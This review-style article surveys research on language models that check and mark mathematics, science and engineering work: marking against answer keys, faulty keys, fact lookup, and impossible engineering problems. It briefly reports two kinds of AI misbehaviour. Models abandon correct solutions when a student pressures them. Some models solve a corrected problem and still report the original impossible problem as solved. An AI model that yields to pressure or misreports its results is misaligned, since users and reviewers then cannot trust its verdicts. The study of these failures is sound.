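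The planted errors were easier to find than most real ones. Each was either a reversed sign in the equation that balances turning forces or swapped labels for members in tension and compression. The reversed sign leaves the forces at the last joint out of balance, so a checker can detect it by adding them up, without solving the whole truss. The unstated assumption in the beam calculation is harder to find because it contradicts nothing else on the page.

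The models differed much more when they had to defend sound work. In this part of the test, a student insists that a correct solution is wrong and says that friends, a professor and the textbook all have a different answer. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases. Solving ability only partly predicted which models gave in.

Pressure may not explain all of these rejections. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask neutrally about correct work, so some models may raise many false alarms even without pressure. Still, a ranking based only on caught errors would have placed all 13 models close together, although some were far more likely than others to tell a student to change correct work.

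### Whose work the checker reads

A checker's performance depends on which model made the errors as well as on the subject. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from 2024, check mathematics solutions by different models. It caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors were not simply on harder problems.

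Weak models often produce arguments that contradict themselves, which reveals the mistake. When a strong model misses a case, the rest of its argument tends to be consistent with that mistake. The beam calculation is similar, because every line after the wrong divisor follows correctly from it.

A checker can seem to transfer poorly between subjects when the real cause is that a stronger model wrote the work being checked. Suppose an office picks a checker by its score on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from open models of 2024, and then uses it on engineering calculations by a leading model of 2026. The checker may catch far fewer errors than expected, and the office might wrongly blame the switch from mathematics to engineering.

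Checkers also differ less when a strong model wrote the solutions. GPT-4o was generally a better checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank on solutions by Qwen2.5-72B. In ordinary-language reasoning, the small model caught more of Qwen2.5-72B's errors than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more of the sound solutions.

How much a checker helps also depends on how similar it is to the model that wrote the solution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's benefit as the percentage of the solutions it accepts that are right, minus the percentage of all the writing model's solutions that are right.

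For example, suppose an author solves 60 of 100 problems correctly. One checker accepts 54 of the 60 right solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 82% of the solutions it accepts are right, a gain of 22 points over the author's 60%. A second checker accepts the same 54 right solutions but 24 of the wrong ones, so only 69% of those it accepts are right, a gain of 9 points. The second checker is much less useful, even though it recognises right solutions equally well.

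Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a checker from a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but no better at improving their own.

This may be partly because some models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. When the same model checks a solution again, it has fewer errors left to find, and it has already missed those once.

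A ranking of checkers can therefore change when the author changes. The model that is best at checking Claude's calculations may not be best at checking its own. An office that uses one model to write its calculations should test possible checkers on that model's work, including at least one checker from another developer.

### General skill or subject knowledge

Several of these findings suggest checking is largely a general skill. Strong solvers were better checkers in all three areas Zhou and colleagues studied, and o3 led in fields as different as medicine and programming. Checkers also fail in similar ways everywhere, such as trusting a wrong argument because it is internally consistent. Someone who learns to question the assumptions in a proof may well be better at questioning those in a beam calculation.

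But general skill at checking can't make up for missing knowledge. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in tests of common sense, social science and specialist science. Checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving it, because the checker only has to apply known rules. But checking which vitamin an enzyme needs takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model with gaps in its knowledge of biochemistry will miss errors.

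Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to separate reasoning from knowledge with 144 pairs of science problems that share a structure but need different facts. In one pair, the solver finds the pressure of a gas in the first problem and the acidity of a solution in the second, both times by recalling a formula, putting in the numbers and calculating. The study tested only how well problems were answered and did not test checking.

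The researchers compared models that reason at length with models that don't, including two models that can do either. They argue that if longer reasoning improved the logic, it should help with both problems in a pair. It helped with only one problem in 63 of the 69 pairs where it helped at all. They conclude that longer reasoning mainly helps models recall facts.

Chance could produce nearly the same result. In the two models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, gains and losses were nearly equal, with 21 problems gained and 20 lost in one model, and 8 gained and 9 lost in the other. When gains are this rare, they seldom fall on both problems in a pair. If all the gains in the study had been distributed at random, only about two pairs would have had gains on both problems, but six did. So the results don't show that reasoning failed to carry over, and may even hint that it sometimes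 did.

*ISOSCI* also reports that o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but lost to it by 24.7 points on the paired problems. However, o3-mini scored only 60.0% on an easier set of undergraduate questions, barely more than its 56.1% on GPQA Diamond. Something other than scientific knowledge, such as how the researchers extracted its answers, may therefore have lowered its scores.

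The paired design would suit a test of checking better than a test of answering. Researchers could plant the same slip in both problems in a pair, such as a number in the wrong units, and then misstate a fact of equal importance in each. A checker with good general skill should catch the slip in both. If it caught the misstated fact in physics but not in biology, the difference would come from knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues already have the matched problems, though the test would need far more than 144 pairs to detect small differences.

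The rankings are compatible with both views. When models range from 2 billion parameters to the best of their time, their rankings will agree strongly between subjects because the smallest models are poor at everything. The leading models are closer in general skill, so differences in knowledge can decide their order. The swap between o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern, as do o3-mini's poor results in law.

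So an office choosing between two leading models can't rely on a lead of a few points in mathematics. A trial on the office's own calculations would be better evidence, but if one model catches 80% of errors and the other 85%, the office would need several hundred calculations with known errors to tell reliably which is better. With only 30 or 40, it could still rule out a model that misses half the errors.

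## Marking science and university answers against a key

Universities and exam boards usually have an answer key, so markers don't have to solve the problem again. Marking against a key is a narrower task than finding an error, and either an ordinary program or a language model can attempt it. Most published scores for AI models in physics or chemistry depend on one of these two kinds of automatic marker.

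### Deciding whether two answers are the same

A marker has to find the final answer in a solution and decide whether it means the same as the key. For the beam whose ends turn freely, the key is 45 kilonewton-metres. Suppose four students answer 45,000 newton-metres, −45, 44.8 and "load times span squared, over 8". A program that compares characters would reject them all. Most engineers would accept 45,000 newton-metres. The answer −45 is right if it fits the sign convention, 44.8 if it is within the tolerance, and the formula if the question didn't ask for a number.

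Even exact algebra causes trouble. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model of 2026, answered P/(3√6), while the key is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key:

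P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

The marking program, which scores a formula by how many edits would turn it into the key, gave the answer a score of zero. A program that compared the answer and the key at P = 1 would have got 0.136 for both.

A language model can recognise rewritten formulas, but it needs rules about which answers to accept, and these vary. The marking instructions in *StudyBench* (2026) allow for unit conversions, reasonable rounding and equivalent sign conventions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the official rules of a science-olympiad test, which accept 6.7 for 6.69 and alternative names for a compound but don't mention signs. *HLE-Verified* lets the marker answer "uncertain". A student who wrote −45 could get or lose the mark depending on the rules.

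An equivalent answer can also be wrong. For example, a student asked to simplify 9x/18 who answers 9x/18 has not simplified it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CompassVerifier* that both models and programs tend to accept such answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) collected 200 cases in which a rule-based program and o3 disagreed about whether two answers matched. Only the program accepted the answer in 100 cases, and only o3 did in the other 100.

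### University mathematics

In *U-MATH*, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) tested how well models mark university mathematics. Their marking test, μ-MATH, uses 271 problems from American courses, chosen because the answers are hard to mark. Four models each wrote a solution to every problem, 1,084 solutions in all. A mathematics program confirmed the answers it could match to the key, and experts labelled the rest.

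The table shows nine of the 20 models tested. The marking score is a macro-F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions. The solving column covers the larger set of 900 problems from which μ-MATH comes.

| Model (2024 or early 2025) | Problems solved (%) | Marking score | Right solutions accepted (%) | Wrong solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 11.4 |
| o3-mini | 92.8 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 9.8 |
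| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.2 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 68.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.9 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 14.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.7 | 74.8 | 62.5 | 10.5 |

Models with similar marking scores can make opposite mistakes. Given 100 right and 100 wrong solutions, DeepSeek-R1 would fail about 23 of the right ones and pass 8 of the wrong ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking would fail 11 and pass 29. Students would have more reason to complain about DeepSeek-R1 because it would fail more correct work, although Gemini would make more mistakes overall, about 40 compared with 31.

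Models that solved more problems generally marked better too. The Spearman correlation between the two skills is about 0.92 across all 20 models, partly because the models vary widely. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved far fewer problems than Qwen2.5-Math-72B but marked slightly better, and the Qwen models specialised in mathematics solved more problems than general Qwen models of the same size but marked worse. Chernyshev and colleagues suggest a trade-off between solving and marking. Their results support this for the Qwen models, but a correlation of 0.92 is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off.

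The older models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt spelled out the steps to follow instead of just asking the model to think step by step, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 69.8 to 81.5, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 68.2 to 61.0 because it more often failed to reach a verdict. The reasoning models' scores barely changed.

These scores are now out of date. The best evidence for a current model comes from *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026). The study used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, with an answer key calculated from 45,441 experimental records. A small model wrote 4,530 answers using six ways of looking up information, and 20.4% of the answers were right.

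With the key, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct verdict on 99.4% of the answers. It accepted 0.1% of the wrong ones and rejected 2.3% of the right ones. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, were right on 88.4% and 85.0%. They accepted so many wrong answers that the systems' measured accuracy would have been 25.2% and 32.5%, instead of the true 20.4%. Without the key, even Opus 5.5 fell to 84.9%, not much above the 79.6% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

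The gap between o1's score and that of Opus 5.5 overstates the progress since 2024, because Chernyshev and colleagues picked problems that are hard to mark. Han and colleagues mostly asked for numbers and told the marker what tolerance to apply, such as 5% for a median, which removed the often difficult step of agreeing on one.

### From mathematics to physics, chemistry and biology

Three tests with similar names compare markers across subjects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, had QwQ-32B write long answers to questions from university courses and competitions. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, built SCI-VerifyBench from 2,500 answers, choosing those on which five models disagreed most about the verdict. Liu and colleagues also used disputed cases to build VerifierBench, and trained their own marker.

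The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the first two. xVerify-8B, a small model trained only to compare answers with keys, appears in both.

| Test and marker | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench: xVerify-8B | 81.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 89.2 |
| VerifyBench: Qwen3-14B | 85.4 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 84.3 |
| VerifyBench: Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 | 95.4 | 85.3 | 62.3 |
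| SCI-VerifyBench: xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| SCI-VerifyBench: GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| SCI-VerifyBench: SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 |

The VerifyBench biology column deserves less weight than the others. The paper reports about 1,000 questions per subject, but its percentages and overall averages are consistent with each other only if biology has about 250.

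xVerify-8B was right 92.6% of the time in physics on one test and 55.6% on the other, so no single figure describes how well it marks physics. The form of the answers explains much of the difference. In SCI-VerifyBench, 30% of the answers are keys that a model rewrote in an equivalent form, for instance by factorising them or using a Taylor expansion. GPT-5 was right on fewer than half of the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. If that figure refers to the 150 rewritten answers in each subject, GPT-5 must have marked at least 96% of the remaining mathematics answers correctly, and at least 85% of the physics ones.

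Rewriting matters less in chemistry and biology, where a marker mostly needs to know that two names mean the same thing. All 12 general models in SCI-VerifyBench scored higher in those subjects than in mathematics. Mathematics was also the hardest area on VerifierBench, where GPT-4.1, answering without any reasoning, was right on 66.6% of the mathematics answers and 88.4% of the science ones. A model's marking score in mathematics is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how well it marks chemistry.

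The models' mathematics ranking carried over fairly well to the sciences. For the 12 general models, its Spearman correlation with the science rankings was about 0.90 in physics, 0.69 in chemistry and 0.70 in biology. GPT-5 came first in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and second in biology. Choosing a marker by its mathematics score would have worked well, at least among these models, most of which date from 2025.

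Trained markers did best on tests made by their own developers. SCI-Verifier-8B, trained on data from the same source as SCI-VerifyBench, scored five points above GPT-5 on that test in mathematics and physics but seven below it in chemistry. The two were level on a separate test. CompassVerifier-32B, from Liu and colleagues, scored two points below GPT-5 on their own test, VerifierBench, and seven below it on SCI-VerifyBench.

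How a task is presented to a marker can matter as much as the subject. When Zheng, Huang and colleagues tried a second prompt, gpt-oss-20b rose from 70.3% to 78.1% on SCI-VerifyBench, while a Qwen3 model fell from 88.7% to 75.4% on another test. Their own trained marker's score changed by less than a point. In VerifyBench, reasoning models scored zero when limited to eight tokens (a few words) of output, because they hadn't reached a verdict by then. Showing the marker the full solution instead of just the final answer made less difference, raising one version of xVerify from 89.1% to 91.0%.

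Li and colleagues also conclude that trained markers are stricter and general models more accepting, but their figures for the share of right answers accepted are unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B has the same chemistry accuracy, 89.45%, under two output limits, yet it accepts 82% of right answers under one and 94% under the other. Nothing else changed between the two settings, and the limit should have made no difference because the model gives its verdict immediately.

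These tests provide little evidence about judging rounded answers. Liu and colleagues excluded numerical answers without a clear tolerance, and Chernyshev and colleagues left out problems that need a calculator. Such answers are common in engineering coursework, where a marker must decide whether 44.8 is close enough to 45.

### Marking the working as well

Many exams come with a worked solution as well as a final answer, so a marker can look for mistakes in the working. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of marking in *LiveK12Bench*, using 2,114 questions in four subjects from 2026 Chinese high-school exam papers. They asked models to look for misread questions, unsupported assumptions and invalid steps. The assumption of rigid ends in the beam calculation would count as unsupported.

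On a sample of these solutions (the paper doesn't give its size), GPT-5 agreed with two doctoral students about the mistakes 82.0% of the time. A panel of several models reached 89.6%, and the students agreed with each other 93.2% of the time. The panel therefore came close to human consistency, but on school questions and with a teacher's solution to compare against. The paper also reports kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, but GPT-5's kappa of 0.82 can't be right, because it equals the raw agreement, as if no agreement were expected by chance. For final answers, the paper reports only that the models used as markers agreed with people over 90% of the time.

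Marking the working changed the results a lot. On questions that are easy to get right by luck, GPT-5 scored 83.0 out of 100 for its answers and 56.0 for its working. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 and 76.9. But the scoring rule exaggerates the difference. It deducts three points for each kind of mistake, and multiple-choice questions, which make up most of the set, are typically worth five at most. A wrong answer also gets no marks for its working.

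### When the key is wrong

Even a perfect marker gives bad marks if the key is wrong. Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, examined six sets of physics questions to find out why leading models scored poorly on them. Physicists sorted the apparent failures into faulty questions or keys, correct answers that the marker had rejected, and real mistakes by the model. The last column shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score before and after the corrections.

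| Question set | Cases | Faulty question or key | Marker wrong | Model wrong | Score before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 → 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 → 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 → 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 → 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0 → 87.2 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3 → 87.5 |

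PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams or are of similar difficulty. In these three sets, 148 of the 152 cases were not due to model error. Experts wrote the other three sets from scratch.

Replacing rule-based markers with language models seems to remove most marking errors. In PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based markers, marking errors caused 88 of the 130 rejections. In UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, which use language models to mark at least some of the answers, they caused 7 of 120. All six sets also contained faulty questions and keys, which a better marker can't fix.

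Some faults are easy to see. One HLE-Physics question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, but the key is −√2. Its author had the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step, which should give 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. The key is 33 nanoseconds, and GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong for replying that there wasn't enough information. One CritPt question leaves out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

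Of the HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, 88% had a flaw in the question or the key. Ordinary coursework probably has far fewer bad keys. Humanity's Last Exam, the source of HLE-Physics, was limited to questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and a question with a wrong key easily passes that filter. Still, a lecturer who sees a strong model repeatedly disagree with the key has good reason to recheck it.

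The corrected scores need some caution because, for four of the sets, Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions, so the scores before and after cover different questions. The physicists who reviewed those sets also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them. When two of them judged the same case, they chose the same group 71% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether the key or the marker was at fault, and only 22 of the 196 pairs disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

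The CritPt result looks the most surprising, because the official answers are secret and the auditors had to work out their own. On the 56 questions they covered, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before they changed any wording. Even if it had failed all 14 remaining questions, it would have scored 66% overall, twice the published 32.3%. The choice of questions therefore can't explain the gap, which must come from differences in the keys, the marking or how the model was run. Anthropic corrected CritPt separately and reported 88.4% for its own Fable 5.1.

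The audit provides little evidence about wrong answers that markers accept. For PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the marker had rejected every attempt. There were up to five attempts per question in PHYBench and HLE-Physics, and one in the other two. Nobody reviewed the 252 questions with an accepted answer. If a marker wrongly rejects ten answers in a hundred and wrongly accepts ten others, its total is correct, and fixing only the rejections makes the score ten points too high. Han and colleagues saw errors cancel in this way. Given retrieved passages but no key, Opus 5.5 estimated the systems' accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right, even though it rejected a third of the correct answers.

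University appeals have the same bias, since students report marks they wrongly lost but rarely those they wrongly gained. To find out how often an automatic marker is wrong, a lecturer also has to reread some of the answers it accepted.

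## Errors in engineering and chemistry that depend on outside facts

Whether a step in an engineering calculation is right may depend on a fact in a materials table, a design code or a drawing. Contest problems are self-contained, so their solutions rarely have the six kinds of error listed in the table, each with an invented example.

| Kind of error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
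| Wrong constant | Using the stiffness of steel for an aluminium part | A materials table and the part's specification |
| Wrong unit or convention | Treating a pressure above atmospheric as an absolute pressure | The convention behind the number |
| Formula used outside its range | Using a slender-column formula for a stocky column | The conditions under which the formula holds |
| Omitted load or constraint | Leaving snow off a roof | The loads that the design code requires |
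| Misread table or drawing | Taking a pipe's outer diameter as its inner diameter | The table or drawing itself |
| Physically impossible result | An engine more efficient than thermodynamics allows | The physical law, and sometimes a further calculation |

### A steel bar that passes the wrong test

Suppose a solid steel bar, 40 mm in diameter and 800 mm long, has to carry a compressive load of 250 kilonewtons. Its ends are free to rotate. The design calls for a safety factor of 1.5, so the bar must withstand 375 kilonewtons. The engineer uses Euler's formula for the load at which a column buckles, P = π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length, and I measures how well the cross-section resists bending.

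- I = π × 40⁴ / 64 = 125,700 mm⁴
- P = π² × 200,000 × 125,700 / 800² = 388,000 newtons

The result is above 375 kilonewtons, so the engineer approves the bar. The formula is quoted correctly, the arithmetic is right, and 200,000 newtons per square millimetre is the usual stiffness of steel.

But Euler's formula holds only if the bar buckles before the steel yields (starts to deform permanently). The bar's cross-section is 1,257 mm², so a load of 388 kilonewtons would produce a stress of 309 N/mm². A common structural steel yields at about 250 N/mm², which this bar would reach at 314 kilonewtons. Johnson's formula, a standard one for stockier columns, gives a capacity of only about 250 kilonewtons, so the bar has no safety margin.

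To notice this, a checker has to know the limit of Euler's formula, work out a stress that the engineer never calculated, and compare it with the yield strength, which depends on the grade of steel in the specification and appears nowhere in the calculation. Checking each line against the one before won't reveal the problem, and neither will looking up the stiffness of steel, which the engineer got right.

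### Which of these errors models make

The errors models make in engineering work show what a checker is likely to encounter. For *SoM-1K* (2025), experts read answers to 100 strength-of-materials problems that no tested model had solved. The types of error they identified included wrong domain knowledge and misreading the problem, as well as calculation errors. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a language model classified the errors in models' answers. The most frequent in mechanics of materials were misused stress formulas (44 cases) and misread geometry (36). In fluid mechanics, wrong formulas and wrong boundary conditions occurred 31 times each.

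Test results differ on how many engineering errors are plain arithmetic. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) set models design tasks and found pure computation errors in at most 9% of cases. The models more often broke a stated constraint or applied a textbook solution without adapting it. For *ENGTRACE* (2025), a test since updated with 2026 models, Gull, Safder and colleagues had experts read 137 wrong answers to exam-style engineering problems. Calculation slips were the most common type of error for all four models examined, and there were almost no unit errors.

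The type of problem probably explains much of the difference. One EngTrace question, about gas viscosity, gives the formula and three of its inputs, so a model has little chance to choose the wrong formula or constant. Design tasks, like most engineering jobs, leave more of those choices open.

Engineering software catches some errors but misses the most worrying ones. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) had models write simulations of mechanical systems. The eight best open models failed to produce a simulation that ran on an average of 9.9% of tasks, and on another 17.1% they produced one that ran but contained a physical or kinematic error. *StructureClaw* (2026), which describes AI agents for structural engineering, warns that a record of passed checks does not prove a design correct.

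### Looking facts up

The obvious remedy for an error that depends on an outside fact is to look the fact up. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* tests this with an ordinary program connected to scientific databases. The program first extracts claims it can check, such as the molecular formula of a named drug. It tries the least demanding check first. Of the checkable claims, 41% needed only a check of their form, 49% a lookup of the substance's identity and 10% a lookup of a tabulated property. If a claim fails, the program gives the model the reference value and prompts it to answer again.

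The researchers ran this check on more than 500 questions with four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Among answers that stated a molecular formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Nearly all the improvement came from two open models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, because the other two made few such errors. Before any checking, error rates depended heavily on how rare the compound was. The models made no mistakes on well-known compounds but got 58% of recent ones wrong.

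The paper calls detection the bottleneck and gives a formula that shows why:

e₁ = e₀(1 − dr) + (1 − e₀)fb

Here e₀ is the error rate before checking and e₁ is the rate after it. The program flags a share d of the wrong claims, and the model corrects a share r of those. The program also flags a share f of the correct claims, and the model wrongly changes a share b of those. For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, d was 0.82 and r was 0.97. If we ignore the small last term, which counts the correct claims made wrong, the error rate should fall to 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%, close to the measured 4%.

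Across the kinds of claim tested, r stayed between 0.80 and 0.97, while d ranged from 0.19 to 0.94. The lowest d was for formation energies, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. Even perfect repair would have left about four-fifths of the formation-energy errors in place, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

The program sometimes missed errors for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its molecular formulas wrong, but the program caught almost none of these errors because it couldn't read the subscript characters the model used.

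Better detection alone did not make the answers more accurate. The researchers added a second detector that asked a model the same question eight times and flagged values that varied. This raised detection of wrong formation energies to about 95% where the program could read the values, but for Claude Sonnet 5 it also flagged 94% of the right values. The second detector gave the model no reference value, so only 46% of the flagged answers were right on the next attempt. Repair is easy in this system because the program supplies the answer, whereas an engineer who learns only that a number is doubtful still has to find the right one.

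The researchers also tried the method on physical constants and isotope half-lives. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, counting an answer with no readable value as wrong.

| Facts | Number | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 35 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Isotope half-lives, all | 63 | 81 | 91 |
| Well-known isotopes | 15 | 98 | 99 |
| Superheavy and exotic isotopes | 16 | 44 | 76 |

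The models already gave nearly all the constants correctly, so checking could do little to improve their accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 initially got every constant right, but fell to 97.1% and 94.3% after false alarms from the checking program. These came from its reference value for the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which is used to calculate the entropy of gases. The constant depends on a standard pressure, and the program had the value for an older standard. Correcting that value eliminated the drop for both models.

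Mismatched conventions caused far more false alarms with band gaps, the energies electrons need to move freely through materials. The database holds calculated band gaps, which are 1 to 2 electronvolts lower than measured ones, and the models had mostly given measured values. Of the 116 band gaps the program flagged, 107 were right. An engineering checker would raise similar false alarms if it compared a steel's guaranteed minimum strength with a typical strength from a handbook.

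Correct facts also don't guarantee a correct answer. In 52 tasks whose answers depended on a looked-up fact, such as working out a molar mass from a formula, checking only the facts left accuracy about the same (83% before and 80% after). Of the 205 flags the researchers examined, 203 concerned claims with no bearing on the answer. Accuracy rose to 90% when the program also calculated the final quantity itself, although one model, Qwen3-235B, accounted for most of the gain. For the steel bar, a program could similarly recalculate the bar's capacity, but only if someone had given it the right formula for stocky columns.

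### EngTrace and misstated rules

EngTrace measures how well models solve engineering problems, but its validation also tested several kinds of checker. The problems come from 150 templates in chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that draws realistic numbers, writes the question and calculates every intermediate quantity. An automatic marker can therefore compare a solution's final answer and intermediate values with exact ones. It also recomputes any arithmetic the solution shows. A language model judges intermediate values that the marker can't find.

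To check the automatic marking, fifteen experts labelled every step of 300 solutions by five models not part of the main test. The automatic verdict on the final answer matched theirs 93% of the time, and the marking of intermediate values reached an ordinary F1 of 0.958. These figures may be slightly high, because Gull and colleagues used the same solutions to choose the marker's settings. But experts later read samples of the main test's solutions and agreed with the marker in 160 of 166 readings of answers marked right and 75 of 86 readings of answers marked wrong.

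Finding flawed steps was much harder. In solutions that reached the right answer, the arithmetic check combined with a language model that judged each step found only 36% of the steps that the experts had marked as wrong.

Process reward models (PRMs) had a different problem. Gull and colleagues tested VersaPRM and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, all from early 2025. The best of the three ranked steps well, with an AUC of 0.825. But in solutions with right answers, where wrong steps are rare, three out of four of its flags were false alarms, and no threshold raised its precision to 80%. The experts had found only 178 wrong steps in these solutions, and 175 of them were calculation slips.

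That left almost no natural examples of a wrong principle behind a plausible number, the error an engineer might fear most. So the researchers planted 60 such errors by misstating a rule or formula in a sound solution without changing any of its digits. A comparable error would be to write that Euler's formula is for stocky columns and then correctly apply it to a slender one. The program's numerical checks could not detect these errors. Four language models, each shown the altered step along with a correct solution, called at most about a third of these steps errors. They did not flag any unaltered steps as errors. If the vague label "other" also counts as a detection, the best result was 33 out of 60.

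The models may have let some of these errors pass deliberately, because the prompt told them to accept valid alternative methods and the numbers all agreed with the correct solution. A misstated rule does no harm to the calculation it appears in, but it matters when a colleague copies it into the next project.

### Problems that cannot exist

Few published tests ask models to find errors in engineering work, and none seems to have used real calculations from an engineering office by December 2026. The truss test by Apostolakis and colleagues is among the closest, and every model caught nearly all of its planted errors. One kind of error was nearly always in step 1 and the other in step 2, so a model could partly guess the location. The solutions were also typeset in a standard order with diagrams, and Apostolakis and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how well models would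 do with real student work.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models accept faulty problems. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and one that a single change makes physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. A model could answer or report that it could not solve the problem, but the instructions did not mention that problems might be faulty.

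The table shows five of the 14 models. The 25 ordinary problems are a separate set of the same types.

| Model | Ordinary problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

Models that were better at solving problems generally rejected more impossible ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70 across all 14 models. But the two abilities diverged among middling solvers, as the results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 show. Sonnet 5 often ran the right check but drew the wrong conclusion. In the gauge problem, it took the impossible reading as confirmation that the beam had stayed on its bed.

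Three stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times between them. In 11 of these cases the model pointed out the contradiction and solved a corrected version, but still reported the original as solved. A program that read only the status would pass the numbers on without the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply.

When Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30 faulty problems instead of 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 instead of 9. But Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the 30 valid versions, 19 instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29. A firm that changes its form to catch more faulty inputs should therefore also test the new form on sound ones.

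It should also run the test more than once. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in three runs with the original wording, then 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the model had changed.

### Critiques of mathematics applied to science

In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons from mistakes in one subject help in another. They collected wrong solutions by small models, had GPT-4o-mini critique each one, and showed a larger model a few of these critiques before it solved a new problem. The table gives the percentage of problems the larger models solved, by the source of the critiques. The science questions are from GPQA, and the larger models date from 2024.

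| Critiques shown | Mathematics | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|
| None, only correct worked examples | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| From mathematics | 59.7 | 72.6 |
| From graduate science | 58.4 | 74.4 |
| From both | 59.5 | 74.1 |

Critiques from the other subject produced about two-thirds as much gain as critiques from the same subject. In mathematics, about one point of that gain came from seeing critiques of any sort rather than from shared lessons, since critiques chosen with shuffled error labels still gave 57.3%. The remaining differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for this comparison.

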